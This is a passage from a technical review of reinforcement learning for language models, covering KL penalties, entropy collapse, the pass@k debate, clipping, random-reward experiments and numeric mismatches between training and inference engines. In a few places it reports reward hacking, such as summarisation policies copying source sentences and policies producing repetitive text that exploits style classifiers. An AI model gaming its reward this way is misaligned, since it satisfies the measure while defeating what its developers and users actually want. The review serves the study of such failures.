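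A corrected gradient explains that improvement at least as well as an easier task for the critic does. A forward-KL penalty in the reward, like $k_3$, penalizes the policy for choosing a token that it already uses too little, so the gradient points the wrong way even if the critic is perfect. Moving the penalty into the loss corrects the gradient and also makes the critic's task easier, so the improvement doesn't show that the critic was the problem. Shah and colleagues saw collapse without a critic, which supports the gradient explanation.

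### What to monitor

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) tracked KL together with perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the policy is about its own answer, while testing ways to stabilise PPO. Rescaling or clipping the rewards and advantages made training steadier than plain PPO. Training also looked stable when normalised rewards were limited to ±0.3, but the curves kept rising, and the paper concludes that the same collapse would occur with longer training. The slope of the KL curve can therefore signal a collapse before the reward does, although some collapses in later experiments on numerical errors did not show up in the KL readings.

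Tracking *explained variance*, the share of the variation in actual returns that the critic predicts, would also check the critic directly. If a lagging critic causes a blow-up, explained variance should fall before or during it. If it stays high, the sampling software and the penalty's gradient are more likely causes.

### Blow-ups that begin with the reward

The clearest failures above came from the penalty or its implementation, but the reward can also cause runaway drift. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) trained a policy with PPO, using writing-style classifiers for the reward. Even with an adaptive penalty coefficient, the researchers discarded any run that ended with a KL above 20, because in their experience larger values accompanied repetitive text that exploited the reward. This is a remark about their settings, not a measured result,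 and it doesn't establish whether the high KL or the repetitive text came first.

Ziegler and colleagues likewise expected unconstrained training on a sentiment classifier to produce incoherent text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, found that human ratings were best with a KL coefficient of around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor with coefficients of 0 and 2. The poor ratings at 0 are consistent with the policy drifting into text that the reward model overrated, but unstable updates could also have caused them.

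Controlling KL didn't prevent reward hacking in Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation experiments. With a fixed KL penalty, their policies learned to copy whole sentences from the source, in 71% of cases for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Human labellers usually preferred these summaries to human-written ones. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that copying appealed to labellers partly because it made accuracy easy to check. A better optimiser wouldn't have fixed this, because the flaw was in the human judgements used to train the reward model.

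## Loss of diversity when answers can be checked

Entropy fell towards zero in all 11 models, from four families, that Cui and colleagues trained on mathematics and code, even though a program checked the answers. Such a program has none of the learned reward model's errors that Gao and colleagues' policies exploited, which suggests that those errors were not the main cause of the loss of variety in RLHF. As described earlier, about three quarters of both the entropy loss and the accuracy gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. By step 800, 94% of the entropy loss and 93% of the accuracy gain had occurred.

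### Accuracy as a function of entropy

Because entropy and accuracy level off together, Cui and colleagues fitted one to the other:

$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b.$$

Here $R$ is accuracy on held-out problems, $H$ is policy entropy, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted for each model and dataset. At zero entropy, $e^{H}$ equals 1 and accuracy reaches its maximum, $b-a$. Cui and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which the policy gains accuracy by losing entropy and stops improving when it has none left.

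With the made-up values $a=0.4$ and $b=0.9$, accuracy is 24% at an entropy of 0.5 nats, 46% at 0.1 and 50% at zero. A run that starts at 0.5 nats and loses four fifths of its entropy can therefore gain only about four more percentage points.

Fitted to the first 36 steps of the Qwen2.5 runs, the formula predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with a typical error of about one percentage point. Two other algorithms gave the same curve as GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B, so the match doesn't depend on the timing of one algorithm. The exponential shape is less certain, because a straight line between the endpoints in the example would give nearly the same accuracy at an entropy of 0.1 (45% instead of 46%).

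A good fit doesn't show that the loss of entropy stops the improvement. Accuracy might level off because the policy has learned all it can from the training problems, while entropy falls because the policy has concentrated its probability on fewer answers. Distinguishing these explanations requires an experiment that keeps entropy high and measures whether accuracy changes.

Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy bonus that applied whenever entropy dropped below its level before reinforcement learning. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests reached 45.4% with entropy at 0.31 nats, compared with 45.0% at 0.018 nats for ordinary GRPO. The policy could improve without losing entropy, but keeping it hardly raised average accuracy. Something other than exhausted entropy probably limited accuracy in this experiment.

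Jin and colleagues also found no consistent relation between entropy and accuracy across tests. The rank correlation was −0.89 for code, +0.63 for instruction following, and close to zero for four of the five mathematics tests. Cui and colleagues' formula implies a correlation of −1 within a run. They fitted it only to runs without an entropy bonus or KL penalty, and they warn that it may not be universal, since other researchers had seen different patterns with other starting models and with off-policy data.

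### An exact reward and 27 possible answers

Even a good answer checker can reward lucky guesses. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, ruled these out with a simulation small enough to compute exactly. The vocabulary is 0, 1 and 2, and every answer has three tokens, so there are 27 possible answers. The nine answers whose first and last tokens match earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. The policy chooses each token based only on the one before it, so it can't compare the last token with the first.

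Reward hacking is impossible here because the same rule defines a valid answer and determines the reward. The software lists all 27 answers and computes the gradient of the KL-penalised objective exactly, so there is no sampling noise or clipping. The table gives the results for one randomly generated base model.

| Penalty coefficient β | Entropy (nats) | Most probable answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), the rest spread widely |
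| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

Dymetman repeated the experiment with eight random base models. At a β of 0.02, the policies gave valid answers 99.6% of the time on average, and their mean entropy was 0.23 nats. The ideal result is the filtered reference described earlier, the base model without its invalid answers. To match it, the policies would have had to move 70% of their probability to other answers. Other policies with the same limitation could have reduced this to about 36%.

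Dymetman's main explanation is that a policy of this kind can't represent the filtered distribution but can easily memorise one valid answer. Real language models may have a similar limitation. Even a simple check, such as whether a text contains a given word, may produce a filtered distribution they can't match.

That explains only part of the collapse. If a handicapped policy gives only valid answers, the middle token must determine both of its neighbours, so the policy can use at most three answers. Its entropy can be as high as $\ln 3\approx1.10$ nats. A policy that picks the first token at random and copies it twice reaches this limit. It scores better than a policy that always writes 000, because it is equally valid and closer to the base model. The objective therefore favours keeping three answers, but gradient ascent still ended up with one.

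Entropy falls for three reasons in the table's example. Filtering out the invalid answers lowers it from about 3.1 nats in the base model to 2.0, and the handicap lowers it further, to at most 1.1. The remaining fall, to 0.04, comes from the path that training took. Dymetman also tried a policy that had no handicap and could represent the filtered distribution, and it too collapsed when the penalty was weak. Starting from a solution trained with a moderate penalty greatly reduced the collapse, which also supports the training path as the cause.

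This is the strictest evidence that variety can collapse without reward hacking. It doesn't show how much of the collapse in a large model has the same cause, because a real policy has far more possible answers and learns from samples.

### Harmless and harmful concentration

Losing entropy does no harm when a policy that used to solve an easy sum in twenty wordings now always uses one, but it can do harm on problems that the policy rarely solves. Suppose that the policy's chance of solving a problem falls from 5% to 0.1% because training has made the necessary approach rarer. The chance that a group of eight answers includes a correct one then drops from 34% to 0.8%, so the policy almost never gets a reward from which to relearn the approach.

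Average entropy can fall by the same amount whether the loss of diversity is harmful or only reflects concentration on correct answers. One way to tell the difference is to check whether probability is moving from wrong answers to right ones. Jin and colleagues compared the average log-probability per token of correct and incorrect answers before and after GRPO. Both rose, and the gap between them narrowed. The policy had also become more confident in its mistakes, which wouldn't happen if it were only concentrating on correct answers.

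Another way is to allow many attempts and measure *pass@k*, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ sampled answers passes the checker. At large $k$, a policy that has lost useful approaches should solve fewer problems than its base model, whereas harmless concentration should not lower pass@k.

### The dispute over pass@k

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained by RLVR with their starting models on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts, $k$, grew. On the Minerva mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine percentage points at $k=128$. Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR makes a model better at finding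 solutions it could already produce, and often narrows the set of problems it can solve.

A model given 128 attempts could guess the right number by chance, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. On the GSM8K test, the base model solved 25 such problems and gave at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24. The trained model also solved 25, with valid reasoning for 23. Guessing therefore explains little of the base model's success on these problems, though the sample is small. Coding problems provide a further check, because a guessed program is very unlikely to pass every test.

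The word "solvable" is harder to defend. A base model might solve each of two problems 5% of the time, and after training, the policy might solve one 90% of the time and the other 0.1%.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 45% |
| 16 | 56% | 51% |
| 128 | 99.9% | 56% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 82% |

The curves cross as they did in Yue and colleagues' experiments, yet the trained model can still solve both problems. It is less likely to do so, but drawing more samples recovers some of the lost probability.

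The sampling settings can also exaggerate the loss. Yue and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens likelier, and kept only the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the distribution. Suppose a trained policy gives two tokens probabilities of 90% and 10%. The temperature changes these to about 97.5% and 2.5%, and the cutoff then removes the second token. A base model that gives them 70% and 30% keeps both. An approach that starts with the second token can therefore be missing from the trained policy's samples even though the policy gives that token a 10% chance. Yue and colleagues also tested other temperatures, but because of the cutoff, a missing answer may not mean a lost ability.

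Several replies accept that narrowing occurs but disagree about its cause. *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) and *SAGE* (2026) both blame the reverse-KL penalty, which they say confines the policy to reasoning that is already likely under the reference model. The penalty can make narrowing worse, but narrowing can also occur without it. One of the models Yue and colleagues tested was trained with DAPO, which drops the penalty, and its base model overtook it too.

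*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that many studies stop training after a few hundred steps, before the policy has had time to find new approaches, and that training for longer requires avoiding over-sharpening the policy. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a more basic obstacle, which is that a problem the policy never solves in its samples supplies no successful reasoning to reinforce. The policy therefore has the least to learn from on the problems where new approaches matter most. The paper reasonably proposes to count reasoning ability as truly expanded when the trained model solves problems that the base model couldn't solve with the same large number of attempts.

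Jin and colleagues' results suggest that the optimiser's settings affect whether coverage grows or shrinks. They varied how many updates GRPO makes on each batch of answers and kept the checker and training data the same. The last column below gives the number of problems, out of 872 across the five mathematics tests, calculated from their published percentages.

| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Entropy (nats) | Average accuracy | Solved within 64 attempts |
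|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 20.4% | 707 |
| One update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% | 732 |
| Two updates | 0.023 | 44.8% | 714 |
| Four updates | 0.018 | 45.0% | 677 |
| Four updates, entropy held up | 0.309 | 45.4% | 706 |

With one update per batch, the trained model solved 25 more problems than the untrained one. With four updates, it solved 30 fewer, although its reward on the training problems was higher. Keeping entropy up recovered nearly all of that loss. But if each test gets equal weight, pass@64 is higher after training in every row, because each of the two 30-problem tests then counts as much as the 500-problem test.

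These are single runs, so chance could account for some of the differences. But a flaw in the reward can't easily explain the pattern, because every run used the same reward. RLVR doesn't always narrow coverage, and making more updates on the same answers seems to be one way to cause the narrowing.

### When one strategy takes over

Variety can also decline before accuracy suddenly falls. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, trained Qwen and Phi models with GRPO, two of its variants, and GRPO with either of two divergence penalties. Every recipe improved for a time on the AIME26 mathematics competition, then eventually collapsed.

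Huang and colleagues attribute the collapse to the loss of distinct *strategies*. Two answers belong to the same strategy if training on one makes the other more likely and if training on other answers affects both similarly. To measure this, they multiply together the gradients of pairs of whole answers, whereas Petrenko and colleagues' entropy formula uses pairs of tokens. On a standard mathematics test, answers that used the same solution method, such as the same kind of algebra, were much more strongly linked than answers that used different methods.

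They prove that GRPO and its variants push nearly all the probability for a problem onto one strategy. They also prove that the number of usable strategies a model needs for accuracy $P$ on $N$ problems grows at least in proportion to $mN^{P-\gamma}$, where $m$ is the smallest number of strategies that any problem starts with and $\gamma$ measures how often answers to different problems coincide. They argue that training reduces the number of usable strategies below this requirement, and accuracy then crashes.

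The second step is less convincing than the first, because a model needs only one working method per problem to answer correctly, and the formula seems to allow this. AIME26 has 30 problems. With four strategies per problem and an accuracy of 43%, the formula gives at most about 17 strategies, before applying an unspecified constant. A policy that kept one strategy per problem would still have 30, if strategies count separately for each problem, so concentrating on a single strategy doesn't have to conflict with the requirement.

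The experiments give better support. According to Huang and colleagues, prompting the models for different approaches showed that these had become increasingly inaccessible, so training had not simply pruned methods that the policy no longer needed. They also propose a warning signal, the mirrored entanglement index (MEI):

$$\mathrm{MEI}=\frac{\big\|\sum_{i=1}^{G}v_i\big\|^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{G}\|v_i\|^2},$$

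where $v_i$ is the gradient of answer $i$'s log-probability with respect to the model's logits. The index is 1 when the gradients in a group are unrelated and rises to $G$, the number of answers in the group, when they are identical. In the GRPO run that they used as an illustration, it crossed their alarm level of 1.013 early in training, well before accuracy fell.

GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, was an exception: strategies could concentrate there without a collapse in accuracy. Huang and colleagues explain that the theorem's requirement no longer applies when there are only four possible answers. The exception also gives some reason to doubt that the collapses were a form of reward hacking. Multiple-choice answers are the easiest to guess, so if hacking were the cause, one might expect collapses on GPQA first. However, this is only one comparison, and the GPQA runs used different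 training problems.

Mesh Learning, the proposed remedy, suggests four methods to the policy for each problem and slows down any that is growing faster than the others. It raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on AIME26 from 43.3% to 56.7%, a difference of about four problems, and training stayed stable. Adding the same suggestions to GRPO without the balancing left accuracy at 43.3%, so the suggestions alone don't explain the gain. With 128 attempts, Mesh Learning's lead on the same test was 32.6 points. All these runs used the same checker, so a loophole in it can't by itself explain why only some collapsed.

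### KL divergence in long runs

Training for longer might let a policy find new approaches, but it also gives the policy more time to drift. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL), which tries to address this problem. According to the survey, ordinary RLVR stalls after a few hundred steps because the accumulated divergence from a fixed reference model comes to dominate the objective. ProRL periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and clears the optimiser's stored averages of past gradients.

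NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) used the same kind of reset while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU-hours on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The team reset the reference model when KL spiked or when scores on held-out problems fell or stopped improving. The first of its eight successive runs ended in instability and declining scores. The second kept the same settings apart from a reset at the start, and scores began to improve again.

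That recovery suggests that the decline came from the optimiser rather than from a loophole in the reward. A reset doesn't change the reward, so any exploit that earned a high reward before the reset would still earn it afterwards. But the recovery doesn't show that the KL penalty caused the decline, because the team cleared the optimiser's averages at the same time.

There are other reasons to doubt that the KL penalty is what usually stalls training. Cui and colleagues' models levelled off early without one. NVIDIA's runs used a penalty coefficient $\beta$ of only 0.0001. According to the survey, the penalty contributes $\beta(r-1)$ to a token's update, where $r$ is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. For that contribution to match an advantage of 1 in NVIDIA's runs, the token would have to be about 10,000 times as likely under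 the reference model as under the policy.

*Scaling Up RL* reports that the KL term may increasingly dominate the loss, but this does not necessarily mean that it dominates the updates. GRPO's advantages average zero within each group, so the reward part of the loss can stay near zero even while it produces large updates. Measuring the size of each part's gradient would show which part contributes more.

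The NVIDIA team still found a small penalty useful for stability and for keeping entropy up. They suggest that researchers who drop it often start from base models, whereas their own starting model could already write coherent reasoning. Even with the penalty, the third run ended when answers suddenly grew longer, mainly because the model kept repeating its answer and failed to stop. The team then added a penalty for answers that didn't end properly, and length fell somewhat.

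Resetting the reference model to the current policy also sets the measured KL divergence to zero, even though the policy hasn't moved back towards its starting point. The readings can then be low even when the total drift is large, as with divergence from the old policy, so the engineer should also record divergence from the original model.

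## Experiments with random rewards

Each answer receives a reward of 0 or 1 by coin toss, so the model cannot learn anything from the reward. It also cannot raise its reward by exploiting loopholes, as it can with an answer checker.

Under random rewards, the covariance identity predicts no first-order change in entropy, because an advantage unrelated to the answer can't covary with the answer's probability. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) point this out in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, but when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on coin-toss rewards, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it.

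The rise in entropy is a second-order effect. For a choice between two tokens, Chen and colleagues show that unclipped random updates lower entropy on average if the more likely token has a probability below about 82%, and raise it otherwise. For example, if the probabilities are 90% and 10%, entropy starts at 0.33 nats. A random update that changes the difference between the logits by 1 moves entropy to either 0.17 or 0.54, so the average rises to 0.35. They also estimated the corresponding quantity for whole answers to 500 training questions. The estimates implied a rise for 358 of the questions, so the fall must come from clipping.

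### How clipping lowers entropy

Clipping discards updates that would raise a token's probability when its importance ratio is above an upper limit, $1+\epsilon$, and updates that would lower it when the ratio is below a lower limit, $1-\epsilon$. In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) work out how each limit affects entropy.

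Under coin-toss rewards, upward and downward pushes on a token cancel on average. Clipping upsets this balance. Above the upper limit, only the downward pushes remain, so the average push is downward. Below the lower limit, the average push is upward. Let $m$ be the average of $\max(A,0)$, which is half the average size of an advantage. The average push is then $-m$ for the set $Y$ of tokens above the upper limit, $+m$ for the set $X$ below the lower limit, and zero for all other tokens. Substituting these pushes for the advantage in the natural-gradient form of the covariance identity gives

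$$\Delta H\approx\alpha m\left[\sum_{a\in X}\pi(a)\big(-\log\pi(a)-H\big)-\sum_{a\in Y}\pi(a)\big(-\log\pi(a)-H\big)\right].$$

The first sum is the effect of the lower clipping limit, and the second is the effect of the upper one. Each term is positive for tokens with probability below $e^{-H}$, so if clipping mainly affects unlikely tokens, the lower limit raises entropy and the upper limit lowers it.

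In a pretrained model, clipping mainly affects unlikely tokens, because a single "head" token usually has most of the probability at a given position. The upper limit allows a 20% relative increase, so a token at 5% passes it above 6%, but a token at 90% can never pass it because that would require a probability above 108%.

The table shows one such position after a first random update, with $\epsilon=0.2$, advantages of +1 or −1 and a step size of 0.1.

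| Token | Old probability | Current probability | Ratio | Average push | Effect on entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.0625 | 1.25 | −0.5 | −0.0074 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.0375 | 0.75 | +0.5 | +0.0054 |

B and C started out equally likely, but B is now more probable, so the upper limit has a larger effect. B loses more probability than C gains, and the difference goes to A. This may be why the upper limit's effect usually outweighs the lower limit's when both limits are set to 0.2.

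The effects on entropy can reverse when no token dominates. For example, if the probability of the more likely of two tokens has risen from 60% to 75%, the upper limit restrains further increases in its probability and so raises entropy.

Park and colleagues prove that the signs hold after one update if the policy sampled the head token and that token was probable enough. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, this means a probability of at least 98.7%. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the head token had a probability of at least 99% at 63% of positions before training and at 86% after 360 steps. The proof therefore covers most positions, but these contribute least to average entropy, and evidence about the uncertain positions has to come from experiments.

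### Random-reward runs with different limits

Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, with coin-toss rewards and three random seeds. Entropy fell with both limits at 0.2, but rose when they removed the upper limit. Tightening or loosening either limit moved entropy in the predicted direction, and a small KL penalty didn't change the pattern.

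Entropy also fell in a Llama model and an OLMo model of about one billion parameters, so the effect isn't specific to Qwen. It fell too when the probability of a reward of 1 was 30% or 70% instead of 50%, and when rewards followed a normal distribution.

As a control, they trained a Qwen model with random initial weights, which gives all tokens nearly equal probabilities. Its entropy varied by less than 0.0001 over 30 passes through the data. This fits the theory but is a weak test, because entropy is at its maximum when all tokens are equally likely, so any small update would leave it almost unchanged.

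The effect requires little clipping. In Chen and colleagues' runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, entropy fell throughout training even though clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens.

Clipping also protects against a more severe failure, in which training collapses. Chen and colleagues trained R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model fine-tuned on outputs from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, with random rewards and no clipping. Accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but around step 150 the gradients exploded and accuracy dropped sharply. This is a single example, but reward hacking could not have caused the collapse because the rewards were random.

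### Why random rewards sometimes raise accuracy

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) drew wide attention to the puzzle that random rewards can improve a model, as they temporarily did in that run. Coin-toss rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse.

These gains cannot come from reward hacking, because the expected training reward is one half whatever the policy does. One proposed explanation is that the loss of entropy causes the improvement.

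Shao and colleagues argue that clipping amplifies behaviour the model already favours. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one such behaviour is writing Python code as part of its reasoning, without running it. The frequency of this behaviour rose from 65% to over 90% during training. They found that before training, 60.9% of answers with code were correct, compared with 28.0% of answers without it.

This shift can explain only part of the gain. If every answer used code and those answers were as accurate as before, overall accuracy would rise from 49.4% to 60.9%. The trained model reached about 71%, so nearly half the improvement must have come from something else.

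Chen and colleagues' runs are stronger evidence against the clipping account. Without clipping, Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved on MATH-500, while with clipping it sometimes got worse. Their theoretical argument is less convincing. They calculate that, for a single answer, the ordinary part of the training objective is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. But under random rewards the ordinary part is noise, which averages out over many answers, whereas a consistent push from clipping would build up. A push one seventeenth as large as the noise in each answer would match the accumulated noise after about 290 answers.

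Park and colleagues suggest that random rewards may affect reasoning mainly by lowering the policy's entropy, which makes it more certain. Chen and colleagues tested this on harder problems from past AIME competitions. With clipping, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's entropy fell, but its accuracy fluctuated without improving much. Without clipping, entropy rose, and some runs improved while others got worse. Two stronger models, R1-Distill-Llama-8B and QwQ-32B, made early gains on the same problems with clipping. Lower entropy is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for better accuracy. Concentrating probability on the model's most likely answers helps if those answers are mostly right and can do harm if they are mostly wrong.

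MATH-500 may have been in Qwen2.5's training data. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the benchmark's problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with random rewards might make it easier for the model to recall memorised answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested Qwen2.5 on newly generated arithmetic problems and found that only correct rewards produced steady gains.

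Memorisation can't explain every case. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used synthetic arithmetic problems and saved checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B. One checkpoint, from early in the second stage of pretraining, started at 13.5% and gained an average of 26.8 points over eight random-reward runs, four of which ended between 59% and 77.5%. The result was far from reliable, though. Across twelve checkpoints from that stage, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points.

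Chen and colleagues also cite the gains of R1-Distill-Llama-8B as evidence against memorisation. But they write elsewhere in the paper that both its base model and its teacher model show contamination on MATH-500, so these gains don't rule out memorisation.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* found that the official chat template, the standard formatting around a prompt, substantially lowers the accuracy of Qwen's base models. Training from that lower score may only recover an ability that a better prompt would have shown. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar criticism of several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, and argue that a claimed gain in reasoning should at least exceed what a prompt with a few worked examples achieves. A low starting score would make the gains from random rewards less impressive, but it doesn't explain how random updates recover the lost accuracy.

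**Biased algorithms.** Oertell, Zhan and colleagues used random rewards to compare PPO and GRPO with RLOO and REBEL, two algorithms that follow the true policy gradient more closely. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy stayed flat under RLOO and REBEL, while GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another. In a toy problem with two equally good choices, GRPO drifted towards whichever was more likely at the start, while a simple policy gradient did not.

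Oertell and colleagues blame shortcuts such as clipping and normalisation. Under coin-toss rewards, normalised advantages remain symmetric about zero, so normalisation alone can't favour one answer over another, although clipping can. The results on the toy problem match Park and colleagues' theory. Two seeds gave opposite results, which suggests that accumulated noise matters too. Chen and colleagues note that, compared with *Spurious Rewards*, these runs used a fifth of the learning rate, shorter answers and different training problems, so the accuracy results aren't directly comparable.

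**Accidental rewards for correct answers.** Chen and colleagues propose that stronger models benefit because coin tosses do less damage to the rewards of their answers. Suppose $n_c$ of the $G$ answers in a group are correct. Accurate rewards, measured relative to the group average, would give the correct answers a total of $n_c(G-n_c)/G$. Chen and colleagues define the damage as the amount by which random rewards fall short of this total, and show that

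$$\mathbb{E}[\text{damage}]=\frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G},\qquad \operatorname{Var}(\text{damage})=\frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{4G}.$$

With 8 of 16 answers correct, the average damage is 4 and its standard deviation is 1. With 14 correct, these fall to 1.75 and 0.66. This could explain why stronger models have smoother accuracy curves.

The formula doesn't explain why models trained with random rewards improve. The average damage equals the entire accurate signal, so correct answers receive no net encouragement at any level of accuracy. The formula also gives the same damage whether 2 or 14 of 16 answers are correct.

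To test the role of the answers directly, Mao and colleagues trained two OLMo-2 checkpoints on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, 16 times for each set of answers. One checkpoint came from the end of the first pretraining stage and the other from early in the second.

| Source of the answers | Average gain of earlier checkpoint | Average gain of later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
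| Earlier checkpoint | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Later checkpoint | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

The later checkpoint gained more from either set, so the accidentally rewarded answers can't fully explain the gains. The effect of the same updates also depends on the starting model.

The prompt also matters. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, every measurement stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The best run overstates the typical gain, but training on meaningless questions evidently could produce large changes when the prompt still asked for mathematics.

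These findings favour the explanation that random updates bring out abilities the starting model already has but doesn't reliably use, though they don't show how this happens. *Checking the Checkers* calls that question open because the competing studies use different models, prompts and clipping, which seems right.

### What changes when the reward is correct

Random rewards give the policy no incentive to produce less varied outputs, but learning from correct rewards can lower entropy even without clipping.

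Park and colleagues removed the upper clipping limit and set the lower one to 0.2. Entropy rose under random rewards but fell when they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on correct ones, though it stayed higher than with both limits in place. Cui and colleagues also saw entropy fall in training that used only fresh samples, where clipping has no effect, so clipping can't be the only cause of entropy collapse.

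Clipping is still one of the causes of entropy loss when rewards are correct. Park and colleagues isolated its effect by copying a partly trained Qwen2.5-3B model, together with the full state of its AdamW optimiser, and giving each copy the same next update under different clipping rules. They repeated this for 18 combinations of checkpoint and data. The upper clipping limit lowered entropy by about 0.0015 nats per update, and the lower limit raised it by about 0.0006. The net loss was about 0.0009 nats per update, which would add up to about 0.09 nats over 100 updates of that size. The test also includes the effects of shared weights and a practical optimiser, which the theory leaves out.

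The same mechanism may help explain an earlier result from Jin and colleagues, in which entropy ended at 0.118 nats with one update per batch and 0.018 with four. Clipping can take effect only from the second update on each batch. With more updates, it can act more often and lower entropy, but the policy also gets more training.

Removing the upper limit may preserve useful variety. Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct three times under each of three settings and tested it on four sets of mathematics problems.

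| Clipping | Solved within 32 attempts | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both limits at 0.2 | 53.5% ± 2.7 | 38.0% ± 1.0 |
| Lower limit removed | 50.2% ± 4.7 | 35.6% ± 1.8 |
| Upper limit removed | 58.5% ± 2.6 | 38.2% ± 3.1 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations across the three runs per setting. Without the upper limit, the policy solved more problems when given many attempts, while its average accuracy hardly changed. Most of the improvement came from three of the four test sets, and the score on MATH-500 was slightly lower. With so few runs, the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

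In a wider search, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was trained on GSM8K with 15 combinations of lower and upper clipping limits. Runs with higher entropy tended to solve more problems within 32 attempts, but entropy had no clear relation to average accuracy. When the lower limit was tightened to 0.1, entropy exploded at all three values of the upper limit. Adjusting clipping to prevent entropy collapse can therefore make entropy explode, even when the reward is unchanged.

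The random-reward runs show that entropy can fall steadily even when reward hacking is impossible, so an engineer can't infer from falling entropy alone that the policy has found an exploit. But these runs can't show how an exploit would affect entropy, because the rewards were coin tosses that didn't depend on the policy's behaviour.

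## Experiments that change only the numerics

Random rewards rule out reward hacking by giving the policy nothing to learn. Researchers can instead use a useful reward, keep the reward, data and algorithm the same, and change only how the computer does its arithmetic.

Most training systems use two programs: an *inference engine* such as vLLM, which generates answers quickly, and a *training engine* such as FSDP, which computes the updates. Both load the same weights, but differences in their arithmetic often lead them to assign different probabilities to the same token. This is the training-inference mismatch introduced earlier. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) blamed it for four failed GRPO runs in which Qwen3-14B-Base was learning to use tools. Gradients exploded in all four, even in runs that made only one update per batch, and the usual fixes didn't help. Testing this explanation requires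 an otherwise identical run without the mismatch.

### Why identical weights give different probabilities

Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. Most training uses BF16, a 16-bit format in which the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. Adding 0.003 to 1 twice in BF16 gives 1, because the result rounds back down each time, but adding the two small numbers together first gives 1.006, which rounds up to 1.0078. FP16, another 16-bit format, has a spacing of about 0.001 just above 1, and both orders give 1.0059. Real software usually keeps running sums at higher precision and rounds only the result, but it still does this rounding in every layer of the model.

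The two engines add numbers in different orders for several reasons. They use different *kernels*, the small programs that run on a graphics processor. The inference engine produces one token at a time, while the training engine processes a whole answer in parallel. Even the same kernel may divide its work differently when the batch size changes.

Mixture-of-experts models have a further source of error. Each layer contains many subnetworks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. When two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding error can change the router's choice, and the rest of the calculation then uses different weights. *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared two engines running the same 24-layer mixture-of-experts model. The engines chose different sets of experts in an average of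 3.7 layers per token, and chose the same experts in all 24 layers for only 8% of tokens.

### The log-probability gap

For a sampled token $a_t$ that follows the text $s_t$, the gap between the engines is

$$\delta_t=\log\pi_{\text{train}}(a_t\mid s_t)-\log\pi_{\text{infer}}(a_t\mid s_t).$$

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example in which Qwen3-8B, running in the inference engine, generated a sentence beginning "The problem states that". The training and inference engines nearly agreed on most of the sentence's tokens, but at "that", the training engine's most likely continuation was a colon and a line break, with a probability of 56%. In a training run with a smaller model, the average gap in log-probability between the engines was small, but a few tokens had gaps close to 1, meaning their probabilities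 differed by a factor of about 2.7.

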